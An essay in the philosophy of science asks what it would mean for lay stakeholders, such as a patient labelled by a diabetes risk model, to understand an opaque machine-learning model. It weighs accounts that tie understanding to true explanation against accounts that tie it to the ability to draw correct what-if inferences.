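# What it means for a lay person to understand an opaque machine-learning model

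## Opaque models, the people affected by them, and the question of understanding

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples. Many of these models are opaque, meaning roughly that the people who use them or are affected by their results cannot follow how a given input leads to a given output. Banks use such models to assess loan applicants, some courts consult them when making bail decisions, and doctors use them to help with diagnosis. Most of the people affected have no training in machine learning. The field of explainable AI tries to make opaque models intelligible to these people and others. Its success is hard to judge without an account of what it means to understand a model, and philosophers disagree about that.

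### A model that sorts patients

Bastani, Kim and Bastani trained a model to classify patients as being at high or low risk of type II diabetes in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017). The philosopher Andrés Páez later used this model in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* as a test case for what people without technical training can understand.

The model is a function f that takes a list x of 384 values, or features, for each patient and returns a label f(x), either high risk or low risk. The features are diagnosis codes from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, prescribed medications, and demographic facts such as age. The patient's difficulty is with the opacity of this function, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes from the opacity of the learning process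 that produced it.

Bastani and colleagues used a learning algorithm to produce that function. They had the records of 578 patients of one healthcare provider and used 404 for training and 174 for testing. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, so the researchers rebalanced the training set. They chose the type of function, a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of questions (is the patient over 50? does the record show high cholesterol?) that ends in a label, and the program combines the labels from all the trees into one. The learning algorithm then filled in the details of the forest. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces the opacity of machine learning partly to this division of labour, in which developers choose the architecture and the learning procedure but do not usually decide the parameter values.

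The forest was a poor predictor. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of positive calls that were right, was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect. A patient might therefore work out exactly how the forest sorts people and still learn rather little about diabetes. Páez also stresses that most models of this type pick up correlations that help with a prediction and are not meant to uncover causes.

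### What makes a model opaque

Any single question in a random forest is easy to read, but the number of trees and the way their answers combine keep the reader from understanding the whole. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) similarly describes random forests as models in which a person can in principle decipher the relations between the parts but cannot grasp the overall decision logic.

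The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity, with computer simulations in mind. In his 2009 version, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know some epistemically relevant element of it at that time. Zednik takes a relevant element to be one that a person could cite to explain the output. Humphreys also calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. Many computations are essentially opaque to humans because human time and memory are limited.

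Because the definition mentions a person, no model is opaque in itself. Nor does the type of algorithm determine whether a model is opaque. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, rejects the common habit of treating decision trees and lists of if-then rules as readable and neural networks as unreadable. Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may do worse on this test than a compact neural network. Lipton also notes that a tree can grow very large while the path from its root to any one label stays fairly short. So a person may be able to trace one patient through a tree that is too large for her to understand as a whole.

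Having a model's parameters is not enough to understand it. Zednik points out that developers typically have them and are often the first to call for further explanation, since the values interact in ways that make the result almost impossible to anticipate. In the extreme case of large language models, Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither end-users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time. A patient needs an explanation in terms she recognises, which parameter values do not provide. The diabetes model is easier to explain in this way because its features are things like age and smoking. Humphreys later described a "representational opacity" in neural networks, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) illustrates with internal features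 that may have no clear meaning even for scientists in the relevant field. Páez confines his discussion to models whose features people can interpret.

Humphreys's definition has its critics. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues against tracing all opacity to the limits of the person. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never specifies what a relevant element is. A scientist may well know every step of a computation if it is divided into a few big ones, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), revise the definition by asking whether a person has access to all the steps that justify the result and can survey them. Beisbart finds this still too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand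 why its outcomes arise.

Beisbart wrote about simulations, but his proposed definition of opacity seems closest to what a lay person would complain about. A patient classified as high risk wants to know why, and would not feel much better after checking the arithmetic. The drawback is that the definition uses the word "understand", so nobody can say exactly what opacity is without first saying what understanding is.

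Opacity also creates a practical problem. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that it is difficult to extract counterfactuals from an opaque model. A counterfactual states what the output would have been had something been different. Answering "Would I still be high risk if I stopped smoking?" requires one. Some people involved with a model or affected by it need such answers much more than others do.

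### Six roles around one model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without asking to whom. They distinguish six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system, and Páez applies them to the diabetes model.

| Role | In the diabetes case | What this person wants to know |
|---|---|---|
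| Creator | The developers who train and maintain the forest | Where the faults are, and how to make the model more accurate, more efficient or less biased |
| Operator | Whoever enters the patient's record and reads the result, often the doctor | Whether these are the right data to enter and the right question to ask |
| Executor | The doctor who makes a recommendation on the strength of the result | Whether the recommendation is medically sound and suits the patient |
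| Decision subject | The patient | Which changes in behaviour would lower the risk, and whether to trust the recommendation |
| Data subject | The earlier patients whose records went into the training set | How their records affect results for other people, and what deleting them would do |
| Examiner | An auditor or regulator | Whether the features bring unlawful or unethical criteria into the decision, and whether the system is safe |

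Decision subjects and data subjects are usually lay people, meaning here that they have no training in machine learning. Most operators and executors are lay people too. A doctor, for example, may know a great deal about diabetes but nothing about random forests. Examiners vary, since they may be statisticians or lawyers. Only creators reliably have the training, though their teams may include medical specialists who lack it.

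The roles can overlap. Someone who uses a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision subject at once. Tomsett and colleagues did not fully agree on how to classify the patient, who is clearly a decision subject but might also be an executor because the patient makes the final decision about treatment. The classification affects what the patient needs, since someone who only receives a decision may want grounds to challenge it, while someone who has to choose must be able to compare options. People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. A loan applicant would like to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender may worry that an applicant who knows this will game the system.

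"Lay" is a coarse word for all these people because it means only that they have no training in machine learning. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that classifying people by role can group doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a model, even though they probably need different explanations. They prefer to describe people by the kind of knowledge they have (formal theory, practical skill with tools, or lived experience) and what that knowledge is about (machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the social setting). A doctor, for example, knows theory about diabetes, while a patient has experience of her own life and habits. Doctors also bring useful habits from working with other clinical technology, such as expecting that no instrument is always right.

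Builders of explanation tools have often had people other than lay users in mind. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, reported on a workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers, and concluded that the tools of the time mostly helped developers debug their own models. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to describe researchers who judge by their own intuition what will be useful to lay users.

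### One output, the whole model, and truth

Suppose the forest labels a 55-year-old smoker as high risk. A local explanation describes why the model gave that patient that label, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all patients, for example which features matter and in what combinations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that people want a local explanation when they need a justification for a specific decision, and a global one when they seek scientific understanding or are looking for bias.

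Philosophers similarly distinguish two kinds of understanding. Understanding-why is understanding why a particular thing happened, such as why this smoker came out as high risk. Objectual understanding is understanding how the parts of a whole system depend on one another. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can have the first without some of the second, so the two may not correspond exactly to local and global explanations.

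Explanations are factive if they must be entirely true to count as explanations. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) gives the usual reason for requiring this in science: without it, the old theory that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston would count as a genuine explanation of fire. By the same standard, a doctor who tells the smoker that the model flagged her because of her cholesterol has explained nothing if cholesterol played no part in the result.

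### A definition with a gap in it

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". Miller, following Biran and Cotton, defines it as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Both definitions rely on the notion of understanding but don't explain it, and Páez complains that they "kick the can down the road".

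The complaint is fair, although computer scientists were aware of the problem. Lipton suspected that the word "interpretability" covered several different ideas. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that much of the field relied on knowing interpretability when one sees it, and they proposed testing for it with experiments instead. In one, people see an explanation and an input and have to predict the model's output. In another, they have to say what must change to get a different output. These experiments are sensible, but a researcher who treats success in them as a measure of understanding is already assuming a particular view of what understanding is.

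Another definition, which Bhatt and colleagues collected at their workshop, is about bringing a person's mental model, her working picture of the system, closer to the model's behaviour. Tomsett and colleagues require that a person gain information from an explanation and be able to use it. A person often has both an accurate picture and a useful ability, but can have one without the other. Suppose two patients have the same high-risk label. One has read a true account of how the forest reached it and follows every sentence, yet cannot say what would happen to the label if she gave up smoking. The other uses a crude checklist that misdescribes how the forest works, but he answers such questions correctly nearly every time. It is not obvious which of them understands the model.

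One answer is that understanding means grasping an explanation that is true, or at least true in its central claims. Philosophers of science such as Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa tie understanding to explanation in this way, and their view casts doubt on whether the man with the checklist understands the model. The rival answer is that understanding is, or is shown by, the ability to use a thing, manipulate it and draw correct inferences about it. Páez defends this pragmatic view for opaque models, drawing on work by Petri Ylikoski, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Henk de Regt. On this view, the woman with the true account seems to have the weaker claim to understanding.

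The two sides disagree on three questions. The first is whether a simplification that is false of the model can give understanding of it. Those who demand truth must reject this or strictly limit it, while Páez accepts it. The second is whether a patient can understand her own label without understanding the model as a whole. This may seem possible because an explanation can be about one event, but Páez argues that she needs some grasp of the whole model to reason about how the label might have been different. The third is whether successful prediction is enough for understanding. Someone who had memorised thousands of past cases might predict the forest's labels very well, and defenders of the pragmatic account have to say whether that person understands the forest.

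## The view that understanding requires a true explanation

Philosophers of science studied explanation for decades before many of them took much interest in understanding. They asked what makes an explanation of a fact correct, and tended to assume that anyone who had such an explanation would understand the fact. In the debate about opaque models, the view that understanding requires a true explanation comes from this tradition. Kelp calls its followers "explanationists" and their rivals, who tie understanding to a kind of ability, "manipulationists".

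### From Hempel to Khalifa

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defines an explanation as a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The premises must all be true, and they must include particular facts and at least one law of nature needed to derive the conclusion. For example, a steel ball on a table starts to roll because magnets attract steel and someone has brought a magnet near it. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek word for law).

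The definition does not refer to any person, so an argument of this form can be an explanation even if it enlightens one reader and baffles another. Páez reports that Carl Hempel and Wesley Salmon both regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation, outside the scope of a philosophical theory. One reason to favor this view is that if an argument had to satisfy its audience to count as an explanation, the same argument could explain an eclipse to one person but not to another, even though the facts were the same for both.

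Salmon kept the requirement that an explanation be true, but in his 1984 theory it also had to show how an event fits into the causal structure of the world, which consists of physical processes, such as a travelling sound wave, and the interactions between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Hempel's theory, which deals only with logical form and not with any physical connection between the facts cited and the thing explained. Salmon also wrote that "understanding results from our ability to fashion scientific explanations".

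Later philosophers in this tradition brought understanding back into the theory. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing it. Suppose a reliable source tells a student who knows Newton's laws that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The student now knows that the entailment holds but cannot see how. Strevens denies that this student understands Kepler's laws. A person can also grasp an explanation without being able to put it into words, as someone might after playing with a mechanical model of the planets.

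The explanationist can therefore say that a patient who has read a true account of the forest, but cannot use it to answer what-if questions, may know the explanation without having grasped it. How good this answer is depends on what grasping is. Strevens calls it the fundamental relation between mind and world but leaves its nature open. Manipulationists can reply that the grasp she lacks is the very ability they have been describing.

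Kareem Khalifa thinks that knowledge is enough for understanding. In a 2012 paper, he claimed that ideas about the epistemology of scientific explanation can capture every philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding "without loss". Those ideas would have to include whatever manipulationists have noticed about abilities. According to Khalifa, the person must know that the explaining statement is true, that the statement to be explained is true, and what the correct explanatory link between them is.

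Khalifa makes the theory more flexible in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* by treating understanding as a matter of degree. Many factors explain why the sky is blue, including the short wavelength of blue light and the way molecules in the air scatter it. Khalifa calls the set of all correct explanations of a fact, and the relations between them, the fact's explanatory nexus. Other things being equal, someone who grasps more of the nexus understands the fact better. An atmospheric physicist understands why the sky is blue better than a first-year student does, but the student may still understand it.

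The context determines how much a person must grasp before we can say without qualification that they understand. Khalifa knows little more about why his car moves than that he presses the pedal. He understands why it moves by the standards we apply to drivers, but not by those we apply to mechanics. Similarly, a patient would not need to know everything a developer knows about the forest, as long as what she grasped was correct.

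Khalifa sets four conditions for a correct explanation. The statement to be explained must be at least approximately true. The explaining statement must make a difference to it, which usually means that the fact would have been different if the explaining factor had been different. The explanation must also meet local standards, which vary with the discipline and the interests of the person asking. Khalifa deliberately leaves the fourth condition loose. Most explanationists would require the explaining statement to be approximately true, but he lets antirealists, who doubt that our best theories are true of things nobody can observe, require only that it be right about what people can observe.

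### What goes wrong without truth

Strevens argues that understanding requires a correct explanation, using the example of young earth creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Suppose that their story is detailed enough to have the form of an explanation, and that they have mastered all of it. They feel that they understand how the canyon formed. Strevens thinks it is obvious that they do not, and that this is because their explanation is false. He says the same of the chemists who believed in phlogiston.

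The example works because the creationists can't tell that they have failed to understand, since their story is coherent and gives them a sense of understanding. Strevens allows that they understand in a "narrow" sense, meaning that they have mastered an explanation that would be correct if the world were as it describes. Historians of chemistry also understand phlogiston theory itself, because they can say how it would account for various phenomena. But neither narrow understanding nor understanding the theory amounts to understanding fire. Strevens argues that when we ordinarily say somebody understands why a thing happened, we imply that they have got it right.

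A lay stakeholder is badly placed to notice such a failure. If a doctor gives a patient a neat but false story about why the forest labelled her high risk, she will probably find it as satisfying as a true one, and she has no independent way to check it. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, report a related argument by the philosopher Juan Durán. The Ptolemaic model, which put the earth at the centre, offered an account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, but it could not give knowledge of why they do. Durán thinks that typical tools for explaining opaque models have the same limitation. He also refuses to relax the standard for different audiences. He thinks their differing needs for information affect how one should deliver an explanation, but not what makes it genuine.

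I think the phlogiston argument is strong against anyone who equates understanding with a feeling or a coherent story. It is weaker against the pragmatic account, which requires *correct* inferences and so provides a separate reason to fault the creationists. The argument also doesn't settle how much of an explanation must be true. Strevens himself accepts that scientists gain understanding from idealized models, provided the models' claims about what matters to the outcome are true.

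### A full listing as an explanation

If understanding requires a true explanation, a lay person can understand an opaque model only if a true explanation of it exists. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that one exists for every opaque model. Their example is a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. The network in their example has 18 layers and sorts mammograms by breast density, which is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms. In tests, it agreed with expert radiologists 77% of the time when choosing among four categories and 87% of the time when only distinguishing dense tissue from non-dense.

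To explain one of its classifications, Erasmus and colleagues propose simply writing everything down: the architecture, every weight, the numbers that make up the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The classification then follows by deduction. In Hempel's form the explanation looks like this:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Law-like premise L₁ | For every input x, the network computes the class scores s(x) that its architecture and weights determine |
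| Law-like premise L₂ | The network assigns each input to the class with the highest score |
| Particular fact C₁ | Image I consists of the pixel values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ |
| Conclusion E | The network assigns image I to the class "dense" |

Their wording also lists the output value among the premises, which would make the argument circular, but the deduction works without that premise. The diabetes forest fits the same form. L₁ would list every question in every tree, L₂ would give the rule for combining the trees' labels, and C₁ would be the patient's 384 features.

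Such a listing could run to millions of numbers. Erasmus and colleagues reply that length is irrelevant, because adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. Suppose a deductive explanation derives a conclusion x from a law L and some observations E. If we replace L with a larger set of laws L* that together entail L, x still follows from L* and E. For example, an explanation of the rolling steel ball that uses detailed laws of magnetic force and friction is harder to read but no less an explanation.

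They defend the same thesis for statistical explanations and for two kinds of causal explanation. The philosopher Yunus Prasetya objected that a vast description of one network would rate poorly on another well-known theory, on which explanations are better if they cover many phenomena with few patterns of argument. Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, grant this possibility but answer that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, quote a similar idea from the philosophy of neuroscience, Gualtiero Piccinini's "explanation by synaptic weights", which accounts for a capacity of a brain or an artificial network by citing the weights with which it operates.

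A patient who receives the listing may still not understand her result. Erasmus and colleagues argue that people can explain things they do not understand. Understanding requires an explanation and a further condition that depends on the person, so complexity can prevent it. On this analysis, people who ask for "explainable" AI usually want a way to turn an explanation they already have into one they can follow, a process Erasmus and colleagues call interpretation.

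### Whether true explanations are out of reach

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez answers that the claim of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. The claim is trivial if "explanation" means whatever in the machine produced the output, since something must have, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true description of what produced the output. Páez concludes that explanations of opaque models cannot meet the demand for truth and that the field should aim at understanding instead. Some of the premises behind this conclusion are weaker than others.

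In 2019 Páez wrote that many opaque models, including deep neural networks, are stochastic because developers introduce randomness into data selection, training and evaluation. Randomness in training affects which model the developers end up with, but once they have stored the weights, an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. Some systems, usually including chatbots, do draw random numbers each time they run, but a listing could include those numbers too.

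Páez is inconsistent on this point in the later chapter. He first denies that there can be deterministic laws from inputs to outputs, partly because no class of inputs will produce the *correct* decision every time. A few pages later, arguing against statistical explanations, he says that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". The second statement is right for a stored classifier. A model can be deterministic without being accurate, since it can make the same mistake about the same patient every time. The diabetes forest was a poor predictor, but one could still deduce each of its labels.

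Páez's main argument is that nobody can verify which weights a network is using. He appeals to what textbooks call the identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, and deep networks usually are not. A tiny network shows why. Let its output be

f(x) = a·g(bx) + c·g(dx),

where g is a fixed function and a, b, c and d are weights. If we swap a with c and b with d, the two terms change places and the output stays the same for every x. No amount of data about inputs and outputs could reveal which arrangement the network has.

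The identifiability problem concerns what can be inferred from the data, but Páez treats it as a problem about what anyone can know. Someone who has the model file can read the weights directly, as the developers of the mammogram network could have done. The swap in the example also changes no output, so by Khalifa's second condition it is doubtful that an explanation of the output has to mention it. Other weights may fit the training data about equally well yet treat a new patient differently. In that case the choice of weights matters to the explanation, and someone with the file can still check which ones the network uses.

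The argument does describe an outsider's position. A loan applicant who sees only the bank's decisions cannot work out the model's weights from them, and the bank may refuse to disclose the weights. This serious obstacle comes from secrecy, and a court or regulator could remove it. It does not show that a true description is, in Páez's words, "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

Páez has a better case against calling the listing a *Hempelian* explanation. Hempel required laws to be general, and Páez objects that a trained model is a conjunction of particular statements about its weights. Elsewhere in the chapter, however, he compares models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Both remarks are partly right. L₁ holds for every possible image, but it is about a single artefact, and few people would call it a law of nature. Perhaps the listing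 is closer to a calculation than to an explanation in physics. Whether it fits Hempel's account matters less to the dispute about truth than it seems to, since Strevens and Khalifa do not require every explanation to take Hempel's form.

Páez also rejects the causal versions. He argues that the signals in a neural network are numbers, so talk of causal processes inside it is only an analogy. This objection is fair against Salmon's theory, which requires physical processes, but it is weaker if causes are factors that make a difference, because changing a stored weight can change what the program prints. Páez wonders why Erasmus and colleagues did not choose a theory of that kind. They had set that kind of theory aside because they thought it brought in pragmatic considerations about how satisfying an explanation is.

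Páez is still right that having the parameters is not enough to understand a model. In a linear model the effect of each input is independent of the others, while in a neural network it depends on the values of the other inputs, through many layers. This complexity makes a list of the parameters useless to a patient, but the list is still true. Erasmus and colleagues would agree, since they also think that complexity prevents understanding. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, because both can accept that a true explanation of the output exists and that no lay person can grasp it.

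### True explanations that leave things out

If the full listing were the only true explanation available, explanationists would have to say that lay people can never understand an opaque model. Páez seems to assume something like this. He quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation of a model would equal the model itself. But an explanation can be true without being complete. "No tree in this forest uses the patient's postcode" would be a short statement about a very large model, and it could be strictly true. Khalifa's first-year student similarly grasps a small part of why the sky is blue. Hempel's deductive form is stricter, because the premises have to entail the conclusion.

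It is partly an empirical question whether anyone can find true statements of this kind about the inside of a large network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer it by examining the parts of trained networks to find the causes of their behaviour. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the assumption behind this work that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They also argue that how well an explanation fits a model can be well defined. If they are right, researchers can get closer to the truth about a network and measure their progress. However, their argument is philosophical and does not establish how often researchers succeed in extracting these explanations.

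In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated internal features that represent Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This intervention makes the evidence good, because the tracing itself relied on a substitute network that only approximates the original. The team reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small part of the mechanism.

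A quarter is enough to cast doubt on the claim that true explanations of such models are impossible in principle, but far too little for a hospital that owes every patient an explanation. The figure also depends on the researchers' own judgement of when they had learned something, and they were specialists reading diagrams they had designed. Anyone can follow the Texas example, but for most results a lay person would need someone to simplify the diagram further, and each simplification could introduce a falsehood.

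## The view that understanding is an ability to use and infer

The philosopher Henk de Regt gives the example of a student whose teacher asks why the earth is getting warmer (*Can scientific understanding be reduced to knowledge?*, 2022). The student correctly answers that the cause is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. De Regt thinks she knows the cause of global warming but may not yet understand why it happens. In the passage that Páez quotes, he adds that she must also grasp how the cause produces the effect, which requires a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect. With such a model, she could work out, for instance, what would happen if the carbon dioxide level fell again.

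Explanationists can agree that the student is missing something. Strevens says much the same of the student who has heard from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's. But he thinks such students lack a grasp of the explanation, while de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski, Petri Ylikoski and Daniel Wilkenfeld all describe what is missing as some kind of ability. These four developed their accounts with science in mind, and they disagree about what the ability is and how much truth it requires.

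### Theories that scientists can use

De Regt first worked out his account with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and later developed it. As Kelp summarises both versions in *Understanding Phenomena* (2015), scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an intelligible theory of it. In his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, de Regt defines a theory's intelligibility as the value that scientists attribute to the qualities of the theory that help them use it. These qualities can include simplicity, a causal mechanism, or a picture that is easy to visualize. Using a theory means building models with it that explain particular phenomena, which takes skill because scientists have to judge which simplifying assumptions to make. A theory can therefore be intelligible to one group of scientists and unintelligible to another with different training.

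De Regt also offers a test, by which a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For example, someone familiar with the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see, without calculating, that heating a sealed container of gas will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Someone who could find the new pressure only by feeding numbers into a program would fail this test. The theory might still be intelligible to him, because de Regt presents the test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

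The reference to context is important to de Regt, who argues from the history of physics that no single quality has always made theories intelligible. In the seventeenth century, physicists generally held that a body could move another only by touching it. Newton's theory of gravitation involves no such contact, and after its success physicists came to regard action at a distance as a model of intelligibility. Lord Kelvin later said that the test of understanding a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it, but quantum theory showed that mechanical models do not work everywhere. De Regt thinks that calling one of these standards correct and the others mistaken would not do justice to the history.

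De Regt limits the risk that understanding becomes a matter of scientific fashion by adding two conditions that apply in every context: empirical adequacy, which roughly means fitting what people observe, and internal consistency. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that meets both conditions and rests on an intelligible theory, but the explanation does not have to be true.

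Khalifa, reviewing *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, doubts that these conditions are enough. A just-so story, made up after the fact to suit a set of observations, can be consistent and fit those observations. De Regt could answer that such a story does not rest on an intelligible theory, since nobody can use it to explain anything else. He excludes intelligent design for a similar reason, because its principles do not yield specific explanations that fit the facts. But he wants to include psychology and sociology, whose principles he admits are loosely defined, and Khalifa questions whether those principles do any better. The objection stands until de Regt says more about how an explanation must rest on a theory.

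Another difficulty is that de Regt's definition applies to scientific communities. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, observes that it requires an explanation to exist but does not mention anyone who has grasped it. Physicists have an excellent explanation of global warming, but a student may not understand it. De Regt comes closer to describing an individual in an earlier paper, *Scientific understanding* (2015), where he proposes that understanding phenomena consists in the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave.

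### Correct answers to what-if questions

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski start from a theory of explanation that James Woodward published in 2003. According to Woodward, an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Consider a clock whose pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth. For small swings, the time T depends on the pendulum's length L and the strength of gravity g:

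T = 2π√(L/g)

The pendulum takes two seconds to complete a swing because it is about one metre long. Its length explains the timing because the formula relating the two also gives the timing for other lengths. If the pendulum were four times as long, each swing would take twice the time. With a record of a million past swings, we could predict this pendulum's next swing very well, but not how a longer pendulum would behave.

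Answering Woodward's questions requires knowing what happens when something changes, not just how to calculate one quantity from another. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the pole does not grow taller when the shadow lengthens towards evening. The height therefore explains the shadow, but not the reverse. De Regt, by contrast, accepts that shadows explain heights in some contexts.

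Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, turn Woodward's theory of explanation into an account of understanding. They write that understanding is "constituted by the ability to make correct what-if inferences" about the thing a person wants to understand. A person who understands something can say what would have happened in other circumstances, what would follow from a change, and how to bring about a result she wants. She understands it better the more of these inferences she gets right and the more precise they are. Some inferences matter more than others, so if she can already answer many trivial questions, learning to answer another may add little to her understanding.

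One illustration of this view is Thomas Schelling's model of why cities segregate by ethnicity. Schelling represented a city as a checkerboard with two kinds of agents and some empty squares. An agent who is unhappy with the mix of its neighbours moves to a random empty square. The board unsurprisingly ends up segregated if every agent wants to be in the majority, but it also does if the agents only want to avoid being in a small minority, say less than a third of their neighbourhood. A few moves change the mix for others, who then move too, and the process stops only when the board is highly segregated. Later researchers made the model more complex and found that the result usually held.

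Few people could work this out in their heads, because each agent's choice depends on the others'. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that understanding belongs to the researcher and the model together. They concede that this sounds odd, but they think it does only because people confuse understanding with the feeling of it. An obvious objection is that this makes understanding too easy, since anyone can press the buttons on a reliable simulator. They partly answer it by distinguishing between understanding a model and understanding the world with it. To understand the checkerboard model, a researcher must know how its results change with its assumptions, be able to adapt it to new cases, and judge which of its parts matter most when she applies it to a real city. Even then she can misunderstand Detroit, for example by forgetting that the model leaves out housing agencies.

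### Feeling, performance and the word "behavioural"

In an earlier chapter, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability and follows Wittgenstein in denying that it is a sensation or a state of mind. He describes three ways a person can show that she understands a thing. She can control it, which includes repairing it when it breaks. If she cannot intervene, as with a distant star, she can still anticipate what it will do. She can also explain it to others, which science requires because unspoken knowledge, such as a mechanic's, does not help other scientists. None of these is the whole of understanding, and Ylikoski specifically says that how well someone understands a thing cannot be equated with how well they predict it.

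He calls understanding a "behavioral concept" because we attribute it to people based on what they can do. Having a good mental model may well cause good performance, but we judge whether a person's mental model is correct by how she performs.

Ylikoski argues in part that feelings are a poor guide to understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues taught people to rate their own knowledge on a seven-point scale, then asked them to rate how well they understood how various devices worked. The participants then had to explain some of the devices in detail, answer questions that experts considered central, and read a short expert explanation. After each step they rated their original knowledge again. The ratings fell sharply each time, and many participants were shocked at how little they had known. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories,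 so the error seems to be specific to explanations. Ylikoski hypothesizes that scientists make it too, but Keil tested only ordinary people.

The experiments give good reason not to measure understanding by asking people whether they understand. But they do not favour an ability account over Strevens's or Khalifa's, because explanationists also deny that feeling one understands is enough to understand.

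### Understanding without a theory or an explanation

De Regt's definition still requires a theory and an explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the computer scientist who wrote about interpretability) thought that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. He identified understanding with the benefits that explanations usually bring: knowledge of causes, of what must be so, of what could be so, and of how different things fit together. He argued that people can also get these benefits in other ways. Someone may watch an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and see why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, without being able to put the explanation into words. A person who tinkers with a machine can learn what causes its behavior in a similar way.

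The orrery is not a very strong example against explanationists, because Strevens already allows that a person can grasp an explanation she cannot state, and could say that this is what the orrery gives her. Kelp concentrates on a harder case for them, Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavy things fell faster than light ones, a light stone tied to a heavy one should hold it back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. These conclusions contradict each other, so heavy things cannot fall faster than light ones.

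Peter Lipton held that someone who follows this argument understands why a falling body's acceleration does not depend on its mass, yet cannot explain it, because the argument shows only that the alternative is impossible. Kelp adds that this person has no theory of it either, so the case also counts against de Regt and Dieks. One could object that the person understands only *that* acceleration cannot depend on mass, not *why*. The case is persuasive only to someone who thinks that seeing why a thing could not have been otherwise is a way of understanding it.

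Wilkenfeld's 2013 account can accommodate the case because it replaces the theory with something less demanding. As Kelp reports it, a thinker understands an object if and only if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify slightly to produce another that would let her draw effective inferences about the object or manipulate it effectively. What counts as effective depends on the context. A pupil who can place the main Scottish cities on a map may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of a primary school but not by those of a university hiring a professor. Someone who follows Galileo's reasoning has a representation of two stones tied together, can think of them as one body or as two, and derives the contradiction by switching between these ways of thinking.

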